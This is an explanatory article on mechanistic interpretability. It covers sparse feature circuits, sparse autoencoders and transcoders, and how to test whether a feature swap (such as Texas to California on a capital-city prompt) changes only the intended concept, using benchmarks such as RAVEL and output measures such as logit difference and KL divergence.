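# Sparse feature circuits: how to tell whether an intervention changes only the intended concept

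## What is a sparse feature circuit, and what does it mean to swap features in it?

A sparse feature circuit is a small set of features in a language model, and the links between them, that accounts for most of the causal effect on a chosen output. A feature is a direction in the model's internal activations that tends to be active when one recognisable thing is present in the text, such as the state of Texas or a plural subject. The study of these circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the computations that produce a neural network's behaviour. Researchers test a circuit by changing the features of one concept while the model runs and checking whether the output changes as they would expect if the circuit were correct. The test supports the circuit only if the edit changed that concept and little else, which a changed output alone does not establish.

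A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how well it fits as the next token. A fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities. The model computes these scores through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention moves information from one token position to another, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes the information at a single position through a bank of artificial neurons. Both parts add their results to a running sum at each position, called the residual stream, which later layers read. An activation is the list of numbers for one token in the attention output, the MLP output or the residual stream.

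### From neurons to features

Most neurons are hard to interpret, even though they seem like the natural units of explanation. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) shows one from Pythia-70M, a small open model, that seems to respond to the beginnings and ends of sentences, and more strongly to any token in a sentence with capital letters or numbers. That pattern doesn't show what the neuron contributes to an answer. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation, which *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives, is superposition. A model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many of them.

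A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It rewrites an activation x as

x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Each feature vᵢ is a direction of length one, and fᵢ(x) is its activation on this token, which is zero for nearly all features. The constant b is an offset, and the error term ε(x) is whatever the sum leaves out. Training minimises the size of the error plus a penalty on the total feature activation, and the penalty makes the features sparse. For Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues trained dictionaries with 64 times as many features as the activation has dimensions. In the residual stream, an average of 54 to 108 features were active per token, depending on the layer.

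This training objective doesn't refer to human concepts, so whether people can interpret the features has to be tested. The team asked raters, mostly machine-learning researchers with an interest in AI safety, to score neurons and features from 0 to 100 for interpretability. Random neurons averaged 32.6 and random features 52.8. Features from circuits for grammatical agreement averaged 62.3, compared with 30.2 for neurons from the corresponding neuron circuits. The features scored clearly higher than the neurons, but with a mean of 62, many may still have labels that cover only part of what activates them.

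Marks and colleagues estimate that the error term accounts for 1 to 15 percent of the variance in x, though their own site-by-site measurements reach 17 percent in one attention layer. Although the error is small, the model's prediction loss rose by 0.24 to 0.58, depending on the layer, when they replaced a residual-stream activation with its SAE reconstruction and left the error out. They therefore keep the error in their circuits as a node that nobody can label. If part of what the model represents about Texas is in the error term, editing the Texas features leaves that part unchanged.

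### How much does one feature matter?

To find the features behind an output, researchers need a number for the causal contribution of each. The standard one is the indirect effect:

IE = m(x_clean | do(a = a_patch)) − m(x_clean)

Here m is a measure of the output, x_clean is the prompt under study, and a is one internal quantity, such as the activation of one feature. a_patch is the value of a on a second prompt, x_patch. The expression do(a = a_patch) denotes activation patching, in which the researcher runs the model on x_clean but sets a to a_patch, and everything downstream is computed from that value.

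Suppose the clean prompt is "The teacher", the other prompt is "The teachers", and m = log P("are") − log P("is"). This equals the logit difference between the two words, because the normalising constant cancels. With invented numbers, if the model gives "is" a probability of 0.20 and "are" 0.01 after "The teacher", then m = log(0.01/0.20), or about −3.0. Setting one feature that is active on plural nouns to its value from "The teachers" might change these probabilities to 0.12 and 0.036. This would raise m to about −1.2, so the feature's indirect effect would be about 1.8. The model would still prefer "is", so a feature can have a large effect without changing the highest-scoring token.

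Computing the indirect effect exactly requires a separate run of the model for every feature, and each site has tens of thousands of features. Gradients allow a faster estimate. A gradient is the rate at which m changes when a changes slightly, and a single backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all features. Multiplying a feature's gradient by the change in its value, a_patch − a_clean, estimates its indirect effect. This assumes that m changes linearly with a. Marks and colleagues found the estimate accurate for most features but too low for the first MLP and the early residual stream, so they used integrated gradients, which average the gradient over ten points between the two values.

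The choice of estimator can change which units end up in a circuit. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) built circuits from attention heads and MLP blocks, and separately from single neurons, in five models. They scored the units once with integrated gradients and once with relevance patching, which takes less compute because it needs only one backward pass. For the same task, the two circuits shared only 23 percent of their combined heads and blocks, and 16 percent of their combined neurons. These units were not SAE features, but circuits built from SAE features probably also depend partly on the scoring method.

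### Finding and scoring the circuit

The discovery procedure of Marks and colleagues runs as follows.

1. They collect pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. For subject-verb agreement this is the number of the subject, in four sentence structures that range from "The parents" to "The athlete that the managers like".
2. They run the model with every activation written out as features plus error. Because the error stays in, the output does not change. They store all the values.
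3. They estimate the indirect effect of every node, where a node is one feature, or one error term, at one token position. After averaging over the examples they keep the nodes whose effect exceeds a threshold in either direction. A circuit can therefore include nodes that push towards the wrong verb.
4. They score the links in a similar way, by estimating how much of an upstream node's effect passes through a given downstream node, and drop the weak ones.
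5. People label what remains. They read the passages on which a feature is most active and look at the tokens whose probabilities change most without it.

Two scores then say how good the circuit is. Faithfulness is

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m(M) is the average of the measure for the intact model and m(C) is the average when every node outside the circuit C sits at its mean value over the dataset. The baseline m(∅) is the average when all nodes sit at their means. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour, and 0 means that it does no better than the baseline. Completeness asks whether the circuit has missed anything. It applies the same formula to the rest of the model with the circuit taken out, so here the ideal is 0.

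In Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 nodes in the feature circuit accounted for most of the agreement behaviour, while a neuron circuit needed about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it. The conference version, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), adds Gemma-2-2B, a larger open model, where the comparison was 500 nodes to about 50,000 neurons. In the completeness tests, removing a few nodes from the feature circuit eliminated the model's performance, while the same result required removing hundreds of neurons in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

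These figures make the features look somewhat better than they are. Marks and colleagues point out that the node counts are not strictly comparable, because an error node is a whole vector and can carry far more information than one neuron. When they removed the residual stream's error nodes, the circuit's performance fell severely. *RelP* (2025), which presents relevance patching, repeats the experiment with the same SAEs and reports the same failure. The evaluation also skips the early part of the circuit, because nodes there tend to respond to specific words that do not recur in the test sentences.

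The neuron baseline has since improved as well. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used neuron activations inside the MLP, before the layer mixes them into its output, and scored them with relevance patching. About 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were then enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness on the same agreement task. So sparsity alone is no longer a reason to prefer SAE features, though readability may still be one.

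The circuit that people labelled is smaller and less faithful than the circuit in the main result. For sentences such as "The girl that the teacher sees", where a relative clause separates subject and verb, Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until 86 nodes remained in Pythia-70M. This circuit's faithfulness is 0.21, so it leaves about four fifths of the gap between the baseline and the intact model unexplained. (The corresponding Gemma circuit has 223 nodes and also scores 0.21.) In the Pythia circuit, some features activate on singular or plural subjects and directly promote matching verb forms. A second pathway uses features that mark the boundaries of the relative clause, and attention carries the subject's number to the end of the clause, where the model predicts the main verb. The circuit for agreement across a prepositional phrase, as in "The secretaries near the cars", shares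 over 85 percent of its features with this one.

That overlap makes grammatical sense, but neither score measures it. A circuit can be faithful and complete for one task even when other tasks depend on the same parts. Li and Subramani found an extreme case among circuits of heads and MLP blocks. Under integrated gradients, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy only 0.7 percentage points more than removing a different task's circuit. Circuits of individual neurons were far more specific to their tasks, but few of the neurons recurred from one example to the next. Li and Subramani also report preliminary evidence that feature circuits lack this combination of specificity and consistency across examples.

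### Transcoders, attribution graphs and supernodes

An SAE describes what an activation contains at one site, but not how an MLP layer turns one set of features into the next, because each feature is a mixture of many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, address this with the transcoder, a wider network with few active units, trained to reproduce the MLP layer's output from the same input. Its units serve as the features, and a researcher can trace links between them without going through the MLP's neurons. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

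Ameisen and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, replace a model's MLPs with such features and call the result a replacement model. On its own, this is only a rough copy of the original. For an 18-layer test model, the best version had the same top token as the original on half of a varied set of prompts. To study one prompt, they add error nodes that correct the remaining differences and freeze the attention patterns at their values from the original run. The corrected copy then matches the original exactly on that prompt, but they stress that it may still reach the answer by a different mechanism.

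An attribution graph is a diagram of the computation in this corrected copy. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the errors and the candidate outputs. An edge's weight is the source feature's activation multiplied by the strength of its connection to the target, so the weights of the edges into a feature add up to its input. Even short prompts can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph to the parts that most influence the output. Because attention is frozen, the graph shows which information moved between tokens but not why it moved. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added that explanation.

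A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes, so researchers manually group nodes that play the same role on the prompt into supernodes. For example, three features for the word "digital" in different spellings and contexts can form one supernode when all that matters is that the word begins with D. These groups can be imprecise. Ameisen and colleagues' supernode for Michael Jordan includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy".

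### Ablation, patching, steering and the swap

The best-known attribution graph shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In this graph, from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a supernode for Dallas promotes one for Texas. The word "capital" activates another supernode, which promotes a group labeled "say a capital". The Texas and capital paths meet in "say Austin". A shortcut also runs from Dallas to Austin without passing through Texas. This graph is one of the paper's successes, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs give satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try.

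To check whether the model really uses a Texas step, a researcher can intervene on it in several ways.

| Operation | What the researcher does to the activation | On the Dallas prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Sets it to zero, or to its average over a dataset | Removes the Texas features |
| Patching | Replaces it with its value from another input | Gives the Texas features the values they have on a prompt about Oakland |
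| Steering | Multiplies it by a factor or adds a fixed amount | Doubles the Texas features, or reverses their sign |
| Feature swap | Lowers one concept and raises another in the same run | Turns Texas down and California up |

Ablation is steering with a factor of zero. Anthropic's researchers usually go further and inhibit a feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its original value. A transcoder never gives a feature a negative activation by itself, so this both removes the concept and pushes the model in the direction opposite to the feature's.

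Lindsey and colleagues first ran the same question with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a matching graph, with California in place of Texas and "say Sacramento" in place of "say Austin". They then returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones. Plain patching takes every new value from a real run of the model. A swap is more selective, since it is meant to leave Dallas, the question and everything else alone, but it depends on more decisions: which features count as California, how strongly to activate them and which layers to edit.

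Swapping also requires both concepts to have features, which is not always the case. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) extracts an agreement circuit from Pythia-1B in which certain neurons are highly active on plural subjects, but only about as active on singular subjects as on words that are not nouns. Someone using those neurons to swap plural for singular could turn down the plural feature but would have no singular feature to turn up.

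After the swap on the Dallas prompt, the model answers "Sacramento", as we would expect from the circuit if the model looks up the capital of whichever state its features represent. Other explanations are also possible. The California group came from a prompt whose correct answer was Sacramento, so some of its features may promote that name directly, without a lookup. Suppressing Texas may also have contributed. When Arora and colleagues suppressed a group of Texas neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct without replacing them, that model still answered with a state capital, but of a different state. The edit may also have disturbed features for Dallas or for the form of the question in ways that a one-word answer doesn't show. Finally, the shortcut from Dallas to Austin remains, so the push towards California has to outweigh it. A push that strong may move the activations to values that no ordinary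 text produces, where the model could reach "Sacramento" by a route the unedited model never takes.

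## What must be shown before one can say that only the intended concept changed?

The model could answer "Sacramento" for several reasons other than looking up California's capital. A researcher has to establish five things before concluding that the swap changed the state and nothing unrelated, and that this change caused the new answer.

1. The intended output changes. The model answers "Sacramento" instead of "Austin", and similar swaps work on other prompts about states and capitals.
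2. What should stay the same stays the same. The edited model still answers a question about a capital with the name of a city, and its answers about unrelated facts don't move.
3. Comparable edits to other features do not produce the same output. If raising an equally influential group of unrelated features also gave "Sacramento", the label "California" would explain nothing. Edits of this kind are matched controls.
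4. Intermediate steps respond as predicted. The "say Austin" features weaken, the "say Sacramento" features strengthen, and the features for the word "capital" keep their values.
5. The edit works through the model's natural mechanism. The edited model reaches "Sacramento" by the computation that the unedited model uses when a prompt mentions Oakland.

An edit can meet one of these criteria and fail the next. For example, copying the entire activation from the Oakland prompt would probably produce "Sacramento", but it would replace the city along with the state.

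A circuit's faithfulness, meaning how well it reproduces the model's behaviour on its own, answers none of the five. The test gives no concept a new value, so it cannot show what would happen if Texas became California. It also measures only one output on one task, so it misses side effects and intermediate steps. By the formula, the whole model has a faithfulness of exactly 1, although it isolates nothing. Shuffling the labels of all the features in a circuit would not change its score either. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) add that researchers have used "faithfulness" for two different goals. Some look for the parts that help the model do a task, while others look for every part that affects its performance in either direction.

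### Deciding what should follow from the change

An edit that changes only the intended concept must still change things that depend on that concept, or it would not alter the answer. Changing Texas to California should change the capital and the governor, but the answer to a question about a capital should still be a city. To separate consequences from side effects, a researcher needs a causal model, a small diagram or program whose variables are the concepts and whose arrows show which concepts depend on which. For the Dallas prompt, the city determines the state, and the state and the question together determine the answer. Setting the state to California leaves the city and the question unchanged, and the answer becomes Sacramento or the name of California's governor, depending on the question.

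Whether an edit passes can depend on the choice of causal model. Suppose that after the swap the language model places Dallas in the Pacific time zone. This is a correct consequence if the language model derives the time zone from the state, but an off-target effect if it stores the time zone with the city.

Causal abstraction formalizes this idea. The causal model is an abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the model has the same effect on the output as changing the matching features in the network. Researchers test this with interchange interventions. They run the causal model on a base input, with one variable set to the value it has on a source input. Then they run the network on the base input, with the matching features patched in from the source run, and compare the two outputs.

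Mueller and colleagues illustrate this with addition. The base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47. The hypothesis is that certain features represent whether to carry a one. The base needs a carry, since 7 + 5 is more than nine, and the source does not. With the carry set to zero, the causal model gives 32 instead of 42. If the patched network also gives 32, this counts as one success. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of successes over many pairs:

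IIA = share of pairs (base, source) for which the patched network and the altered causal model give the same answer

For the carry hypothesis, the best method's IIA averaged only 54 percent across the layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and the results for Gemma-2-2B were at chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may represent it in a form that linear methods miss. So a researcher can't tell from a low IIA whether the features or the causal model was wrong.

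A good IIA for a set of features doesn't guarantee that a feature swap with hand-picked strengths and negative activations will be equally selective. Interchange interventions, like other patching, use only values from real runs of the model, whereas such a swap uses values that don't come from real runs.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses interchange interventions to find the features in the first place. In one common version, the researcher looks for a subspace, a set of k perpendicular directions, and replaces only the part of the activation that lies in it:

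h_new = h_base + WᵀW (h_source − h_base)

Here h_base and h_source are the activations on the two inputs, and the rows of W are the k directions. Training starts from random directions and keeps the model's own weights fixed, adjusting W by gradient descent until the patched model gives a high probability to the answer that the causal model predicts. The researcher then measures IIA on new pairs. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, describe the full method as learning one subspace for each variable and one more for everything irrelevant.

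DAS is a demanding comparison for SAE features because it is trained directly to produce the right answer. This also makes a high DAS score weaker evidence about the model than it appears, because training can settle on any subspace that produces the answer, including one that works through a pathway the model does not normally use.

### Cause, isolation and their mean

The standard test of the first two criteria is RAVEL, short for Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024). It contains entities of five types, including 3,552 cities, and several attributes for each. The attributes of a city are its country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude. To test whether a method has found the features for a city's continent, a researcher patches the proposed features from a prompt about Tokyo into a prompt about Paris. The model should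 then complete "Paris is in the continent of" with "Asia", but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

Huang and colleagues define three scores for an attribute A:

Cause = share of trials asking about A in which the answer changes to the source entity's value

Iso = share of trials asking about another attribute in which the answer stays the same, averaged over the other attributes

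Disentangle = ½ (Cause + Iso)

The mean of Cause and Iso is convenient for rankings, but it can favour an edit that makes the intended change less often. An edit with a Cause of 0.90 and an Iso of 0.60 scores 0.75. Another with 0.70 and 0.85 scores 0.775, although it fails to make the intended change three times as often. Which edit is better depends on its purpose. The low end of the scale is also misleading, because an edit that does nothing has a Cause near 0 and an Iso near 1, so it scores about 0.5. An edit that perfectly replaced one city with another would score about the same.

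Results for two attributes in Llama2-7B show how much information the mean can omit. The scores are percentages, measured on cities not used to train the methods. Multi-task DAS, introduced by Huang and colleagues, extends DAS by also penalising changes to the other attributes during training.

| Method | Attribute | Cause | Iso | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | Language | 5.0 | 91.8 | 48 |
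| SAE features | Country | 70.0 | 40.4 | 55 |
| DAS | Language | 74.0 | 36.3 | 55 |
| DAS | Country | 83.8 | 30.1 | 57 |
| Multi-task DAS | Language | 51.7 | 86.4 | 69 |
| Multi-task DAS | Country | 65.6 | 82.7 | 74 |

The SAE edits for language almost never worked, which is probably why they changed so little else. The country edits usually worked, but they also changed most of the answers that should have stayed the same. The mean scores for language and country differ by only seven points. Huang and colleagues found that editing more dimensions tends to raise Cause but lower Iso.

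Iso also depends on the debatable causal assumption that changing a city's country should not change its continent. Huang and colleagues point out that a city's country entails its continent. Yet if an edit moves Paris to Japan and the model then places Paris in Asia, Iso counts the change of continent as an error. For a perfect score, the model would have to place Paris in both Japan and Europe. This is reasonable if the model stores the two facts separately, but if it derives the continent from the country, the score penalises a correct edit. By the same rule, an edit that changes Texas to California would lose points for also changing the governor.

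A low Iso can result from the structure of the model as well as from a careless edit. All five supervised methods that Huang and colleagues tried had difficulty separating country from language, and latitude from longitude. When methods with different training objectives fail on the same pairs, the model probably links those attributes. Iso can also vary with depth. For the country features that multi-task DAS found, it rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, so an edit that is selective late in the model might not be selective earlier.

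### How SAE features have scored

Huang and colleagues trained their own SAEs and chose the features for each attribute with a simple classifier. Averaged over all five entity types, edits to these features scored 48.6 on unseen entities and 46.8 on unseen prompts. Multi-task DAS scored 60.1 and 65.6, and replacing the whole activation scored 40.5 and 39.5. Since an edit with no effect would score close to 50, the SAE edits scored on average about the same as leaving the model unchanged.

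A year later, Mueller and colleagues tested SAEs under more favourable conditions, using two large public collections, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, and selecting features by training a mask to maximise IIA. For Gemma-2-2B, the SAE features averaged 64 percent on continent, 49 on country and 53 on language across layers. Applying the same selection procedure to the raw dimensions of the activation gave 66, 53 and 54, and DAS gave 75, 57 and 62. Half of the test prompts ask about the edited attribute, so making no edit would again score roughly 50. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that SAE features, at least for these SAEs, are the natural units in which a model represents facts about cities.

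*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a later competition built on the same benchmark, in which entrants made substantial gains by using non-linear functions to find features. But Grant and colleagues cite an argument by Sutter and colleagues (2025) that, under certain assumptions, a powerful enough non-linear map can align any causal model with a network. If that is right, a high IIA from a flexible method may come from the map and reveal little about the network.

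The most recent scores come from *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of SAE tests that includes a version of RAVEL. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the RAVEL test five times on one Gemma Scope SAE and got average scores of 0.706 for Disentangle and 0.676 for Cause. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports 0.717 overall for SAEs on the same layer of the same model, with 0.698 for Cause and 0.736 for isolation. In these tests, the intended change still failed in about three trials out of ten, and about a quarter of the other answers changed. These scores are not comparable with the earlier 48.6, which came from a different model and a different way of choosing features.

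Chanin's repeated runs also show how much of a difference between two SAEs is noise. Cause varied so much between runs that two single runs have to differ by 0.075 before the difference is reliable. The Disentangle score, which is the mean of Cause and isolation, hardly varied, so the two must have moved in opposite directions by similar amounts. The mean is steady partly because it cancels out the variation that matters most to someone planning an edit. Chanin could check several other SAE benchmarks against synthetic data with known features, but not RAVEL, which needs a real language model.

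A more basic problem is that a moderate RAVEL score is no evidence that training found the model's own features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests SAEs whose feature directions are random and stay fixed while the rest of the network trains. They scored 0.57 to 0.62 on RAVEL, which is not far above the 0.5 for doing nothing but is equivalent to fully trained SAEs in the same comparison. A large enough collection of arbitrary directions may contain some combination that changes the model's answer.

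### A yardstick built from known concepts

A score of 0.7 is hard to interpret without knowing what a good edit could achieve on the same task. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) provides this comparison for sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small should complete with "Mary". Earlier research had identified the attention heads that do this and the information they use: the name of the indirect object (Mary), the name of the repeated subject (John), and which of the two comes first.

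For each possible value of these attributes, the team calculated a feature directly:

u(object = Mary) = average activation over prompts whose indirect object is Mary − average activation over all prompts

Together, these features form a supervised dictionary. Adding the overall average and the three features that apply to a prompt approximates the prompt's activation. To change Mary to Alice, Makelov and colleagues subtract u(object = Mary) from the activation and add u(object = Alice). For comparison, they run the same prompt with Alice's name in place of Mary's and patch the activation from that run into the original one. The edit accuracy is the share of cases in which the calculated edit and the patch lead to the same next token.

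Makelov and colleagues also measure how much of the activation an edit replaces, because the number of edited features doesn't show how selective the edit is. If an SAE had one feature for every combination of object, subject and order, roughly 100,000 in this dataset, one feature would describe each prompt perfectly. Exchanging that feature for another would always give the right answer, but it would overwrite all three attributes at once. Their measure assigns each active feature its share of the reconstructed activation, with the shares adding up to 1, and adds up the shares of the features removed. A good edit has high accuracy and removes about as much as the supervised edit does.

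With a budget of two features per edit, standard SAEs did much worse than the supervised dictionary. Two newer designs, gated and top-k SAEs, came close to it, particularly when the team selected the features that best approximated the desired activation. Selecting features by their match to the label was less effective. A feature swap on an attribution graph usually relies on labels, so it resembles this second, harder condition. All the successful SAEs had also been trained on sentences from this one task. Standard SAEs trained on general web text did worse still.

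Reproducing a behaviour is different from controlling it. The model still did the task well with its activations replaced by reconstructions from the standard task-trained SAEs, but the same SAEs did poorly at changing one attribute at a time.

Makelov and colleagues also ran a control with random, frozen directions, which performed significantly worse than trained SAEs. That conflicts with the RAVEL result in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. The models and tasks differ, but the limit of two features may partly explain the conflict, since a method that can use only two directions is unlikely to produce the right change from random ones. If so, a tight limit on the number of features makes an editing test more informative.

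The yardstick requires knowing the relevant attributes beforehand. Makelov and colleagues took theirs from an existing circuit analysis and found that the choice of attributes was crucial to the quality of the approximation. No such analysis exists for most questions about a language model.

### Labelled features can be narrower or wider than the concept

Even a carefully controlled swap edits features, but the claim is about a concept. Editing the features is equivalent to editing the concept only if the features are active on all cases of the concept and on nothing else. Makelov and colleagues measure this with recall, the share of the concept's cases on which the feature is active, and precision, the share of the feature's active cases that belong to the concept. They combine the two in an F1 score and treat 0.8 as a clear match. A score of 0.8 guarantees only that recall and precision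 are each at least about 0.67, so a feature with a clear label may still be inactive on up to a third of the concept's cases.

Feature splitting makes a labelled set too narrow. In the sentences about Mary and John, the order of the names has only two possible values, so two features would be enough, but the SAEs produced ten or more. Each was active on a small group of prompts with no apparent common meaning. When the team changed the random seed or the training data, more features recurred than chance would predict, so overfitting is not the whole explanation. In a simplified simulation, splitting could achieve a lower training loss than the two ideal features. A researcher who labels the features active on one prompt may therefore capture only part of the concept, in which case the edit would work on that prompt but fail on others.

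Absorption produces both errors together. It occurs when a specific feature takes over the content of a general one, so that the general feature stays inactive where we would expect it to be active. Suppose an SAE has features for Texas and Dallas, and the direction of the Dallas feature already includes "in Texas". The Texas feature may then be inactive on the word "Dallas". In that case, turning down the Texas feature misses the part of the concept carried by the Dallas feature, while turning down the Dallas feature removes the state along with the city.

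SAEs learn very few features for some concepts. At one attention head that uses both names, Makelov and colleagues found SAE features for up to 85 percent of the indirect-object names but for at most 10 percent of the subject names. Removing information about either name changed the logit difference by a similar amount, about 0.5, so the gap doesn't reflect a difference in importance. The indirect-object names had slightly larger activations, and when the team shrank those activations, more features for subject names appeared.

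Reducing splitting and absorption does not necessarily make edits more selective. *C²R* (2026) presents a training method that reduces both, but its SAEs scored about the same on RAVEL as standard ones. One possible reason is that a RAVEL edit can use many features for one attribute, so splitting does little harm. Splitting is a bigger problem for a swap that uses only a few hand-picked features.

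### Controlling an output and explaining it

Saying that an edit controls the output is different from saying that the model uses the edited feature in that way. Chaudhary and Geiger draw this distinction in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (2024), where they say that steering and model editing concern how people can control a model, while they ask how a model uses representations to control itself.

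For a claim about control, the first two criteria are nearly enough. The edit has to produce the intended output and leave other behaviour unchanged across the prompts on which someone plans to use it. A random direction that did this reliably would be as good as a feature with a perfect label, and it wouldn't matter if the edited activations were unlike anything the model normally produces. RAVEL scores and edit accuracy are mostly evidence about control.

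A claim about mechanism also needs the other three checks. Matched controls tie the effect to the intended concept, the intermediate features show whether the effect travels along the predicted path, and a comparison with unedited runs shows whether the model uses that path without the edit. How much an unnatural activation matters depends on the claim, as Grant and colleagues argue. A departure from normal values that doesn't affect a conclusion about what a layer does overall can still undermine one about the individual steps inside it.

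Failure to control an output is also ambiguous evidence about mechanism. In experiments with artificial languages, *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) found SAE features with recognisable meanings, but intervening on them did not have the intended effects. Those features may have tracked something that the model didn't use. In GPT-2 Small, however, editing a component that the model does use can have little effect, because the circuit contains backup heads that do the same job. Similarly, if the model had still answered "Austin" after the state swap, that would not have ruled out a Texas step, because the shortcut from Dallas to Austin could have produced the same answer.

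## What does a change in the top token show?

A swap meets the first criterion if the intended output changes, but whether it has changed depends on the measure. The simplest check is whether the expected answer has become the top token, the one with the highest logit. This check can pass even when the edit hasn't raised the answer's logit, and it can fail when the edit has raised it a lot.

### Five measures of the same edit

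Besides the top token, researchers use the probability of the expected answer, its rank among all tokens, and the logit difference between it and the original answer. The fifth measure, KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, covers the whole output distribution:

KL(P‖Q) = Σₜ P(t) log (P(t) / Q(t))

P(t) is the probability of token t in the unedited model, and Q(t) is its probability after the edit. KL is zero if the two distributions are identical, and it grows as the edited model gives lower probabilities to tokens that were likely under the unedited model.

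Suppose the logits on the Dallas prompt are 10 for Austin, 8 for Sacramento and 6 for Denver, and a researcher tries to change Texas to California. The table compares three possible results. The numbers are invented, and the probabilities and KL values are calculated as if the three capitals were the entire vocabulary.

| | Unedited | Edit A | Edit B | Edit C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 10 | 7.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
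| Sacramento | 8 | 8 | 9.8 | 11 |
| Denver | 6 | 6 | 6 | 10.9 |
| Top token | Austin | Sacramento | Austin | Sacramento |
| Rank of Sacramento | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Probability of Sacramento | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Sacramento minus Austin | −2 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| Sacramento minus Denver | 2 | 2 | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| KL from the unedited model | 0 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.91 |

Edit A makes Sacramento the top token only because Austin fell and Sacramento was already second. Damaging the Texas features could do this whatever the researcher put in their place. Sacramento's probability rises from 0.12 to 0.57, but this is also misleading, because probabilities must add up to 1 and the other tokens gain whatever Austin loses. Sacramento's lead over Denver stays at 2, so the edit did not favour Sacramento in particular.

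Edit B raises only Sacramento's logit, as a good swap should, but not quite enough to overtake Austin. The top token and the rank stay the same, while the logit difference between Austin and Sacramento shrinks from 2 to 0.2.

In edit C, the logits of nearly every capital rise. Sacramento's is the highest, but Denver's is only 0.1 lower, so the edit mostly made the model more likely to name some other capital. The logit difference between Sacramento and Austin is 0.5, the same as in edit A. A researcher who recorded only that difference could not distinguish the two edits from each other, or either one from an edit that really changed the state.

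KL measures how much the output changed, but not whether it changed in the right way. If an edit swapped the logits of Austin and Sacramento and left Denver's unchanged, KL would be 1.50, higher than for any of the three faulty edits. It would be better to use KL to compare the edited model's output with the same model's output on the Oakland prompt, where a small value would be a good sign.

Adding the same number to every logit also leaves the probabilities unchanged, so edit A gives the same probabilities as an edit that keeps Austin at 10 and raises every other token's logit by 2.5. Sacramento "gained nothing" only in the sense that its logit did not rise relative to those of tokens such as Denver. A researcher therefore needs to compare the target with at least one competing answer besides the original to see whether an edit favoured the target.

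### How published swaps have measured the output

On the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues also replaced the Texas features with features for places other than California. Places that were not US states needed a larger injection before the output changed, and they suggest that these features may fit less naturally into the circuit. They consider the output the most important evidence from their interventions because it is easy to interpret and the method does not force it, whereas some effects on intermediate features agree with the graph by construction.

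The answer "Sacramento" alone could come from an edit like A or C. Suppressing the source concept is enough to change the answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which named other state capitals when Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the Dallas features without adding anything. Trying several replacements is a useful check, because the suppression of Texas is the same each time. If the answer changes to match each replacement, suppression alone can't explain it. Lindsey and colleagues also chose their labels and groups before they measured any effects, so they could not regroup the features until a swap worked. But they adjusted the strength in each case according to what it took to change the output.

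Measuring the probability of an answer can reveal an effect even when the top token doesn't change. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a language model to sort the features of Gemma-2-2B into groups, called supernodes, on 100 questions about capitals. Half the questions had a US state as the intermediate step and half had a country. The method found a supernode for the intermediate step on 97 of them. Setting these supernodes to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling them raised it, including on questions that the model had got wrong. The increase is more informative, because almost any damage to the model might lower the probability of a correct answer but is unlikely to raise it. Neither operation replaces one state with another, so the test shows that the supernode supports the answer, but not whether the model would look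 up a different capital for a different state.

A rank can also record progress short of a flip. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models, scores its concept swaps this way. It does not use SAE features. For each token it finds a direction that, on average over many contexts, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. In one experiment the model has to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. If the model has settled on soccer, the researchers exchange soccer with rugby:

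h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c)

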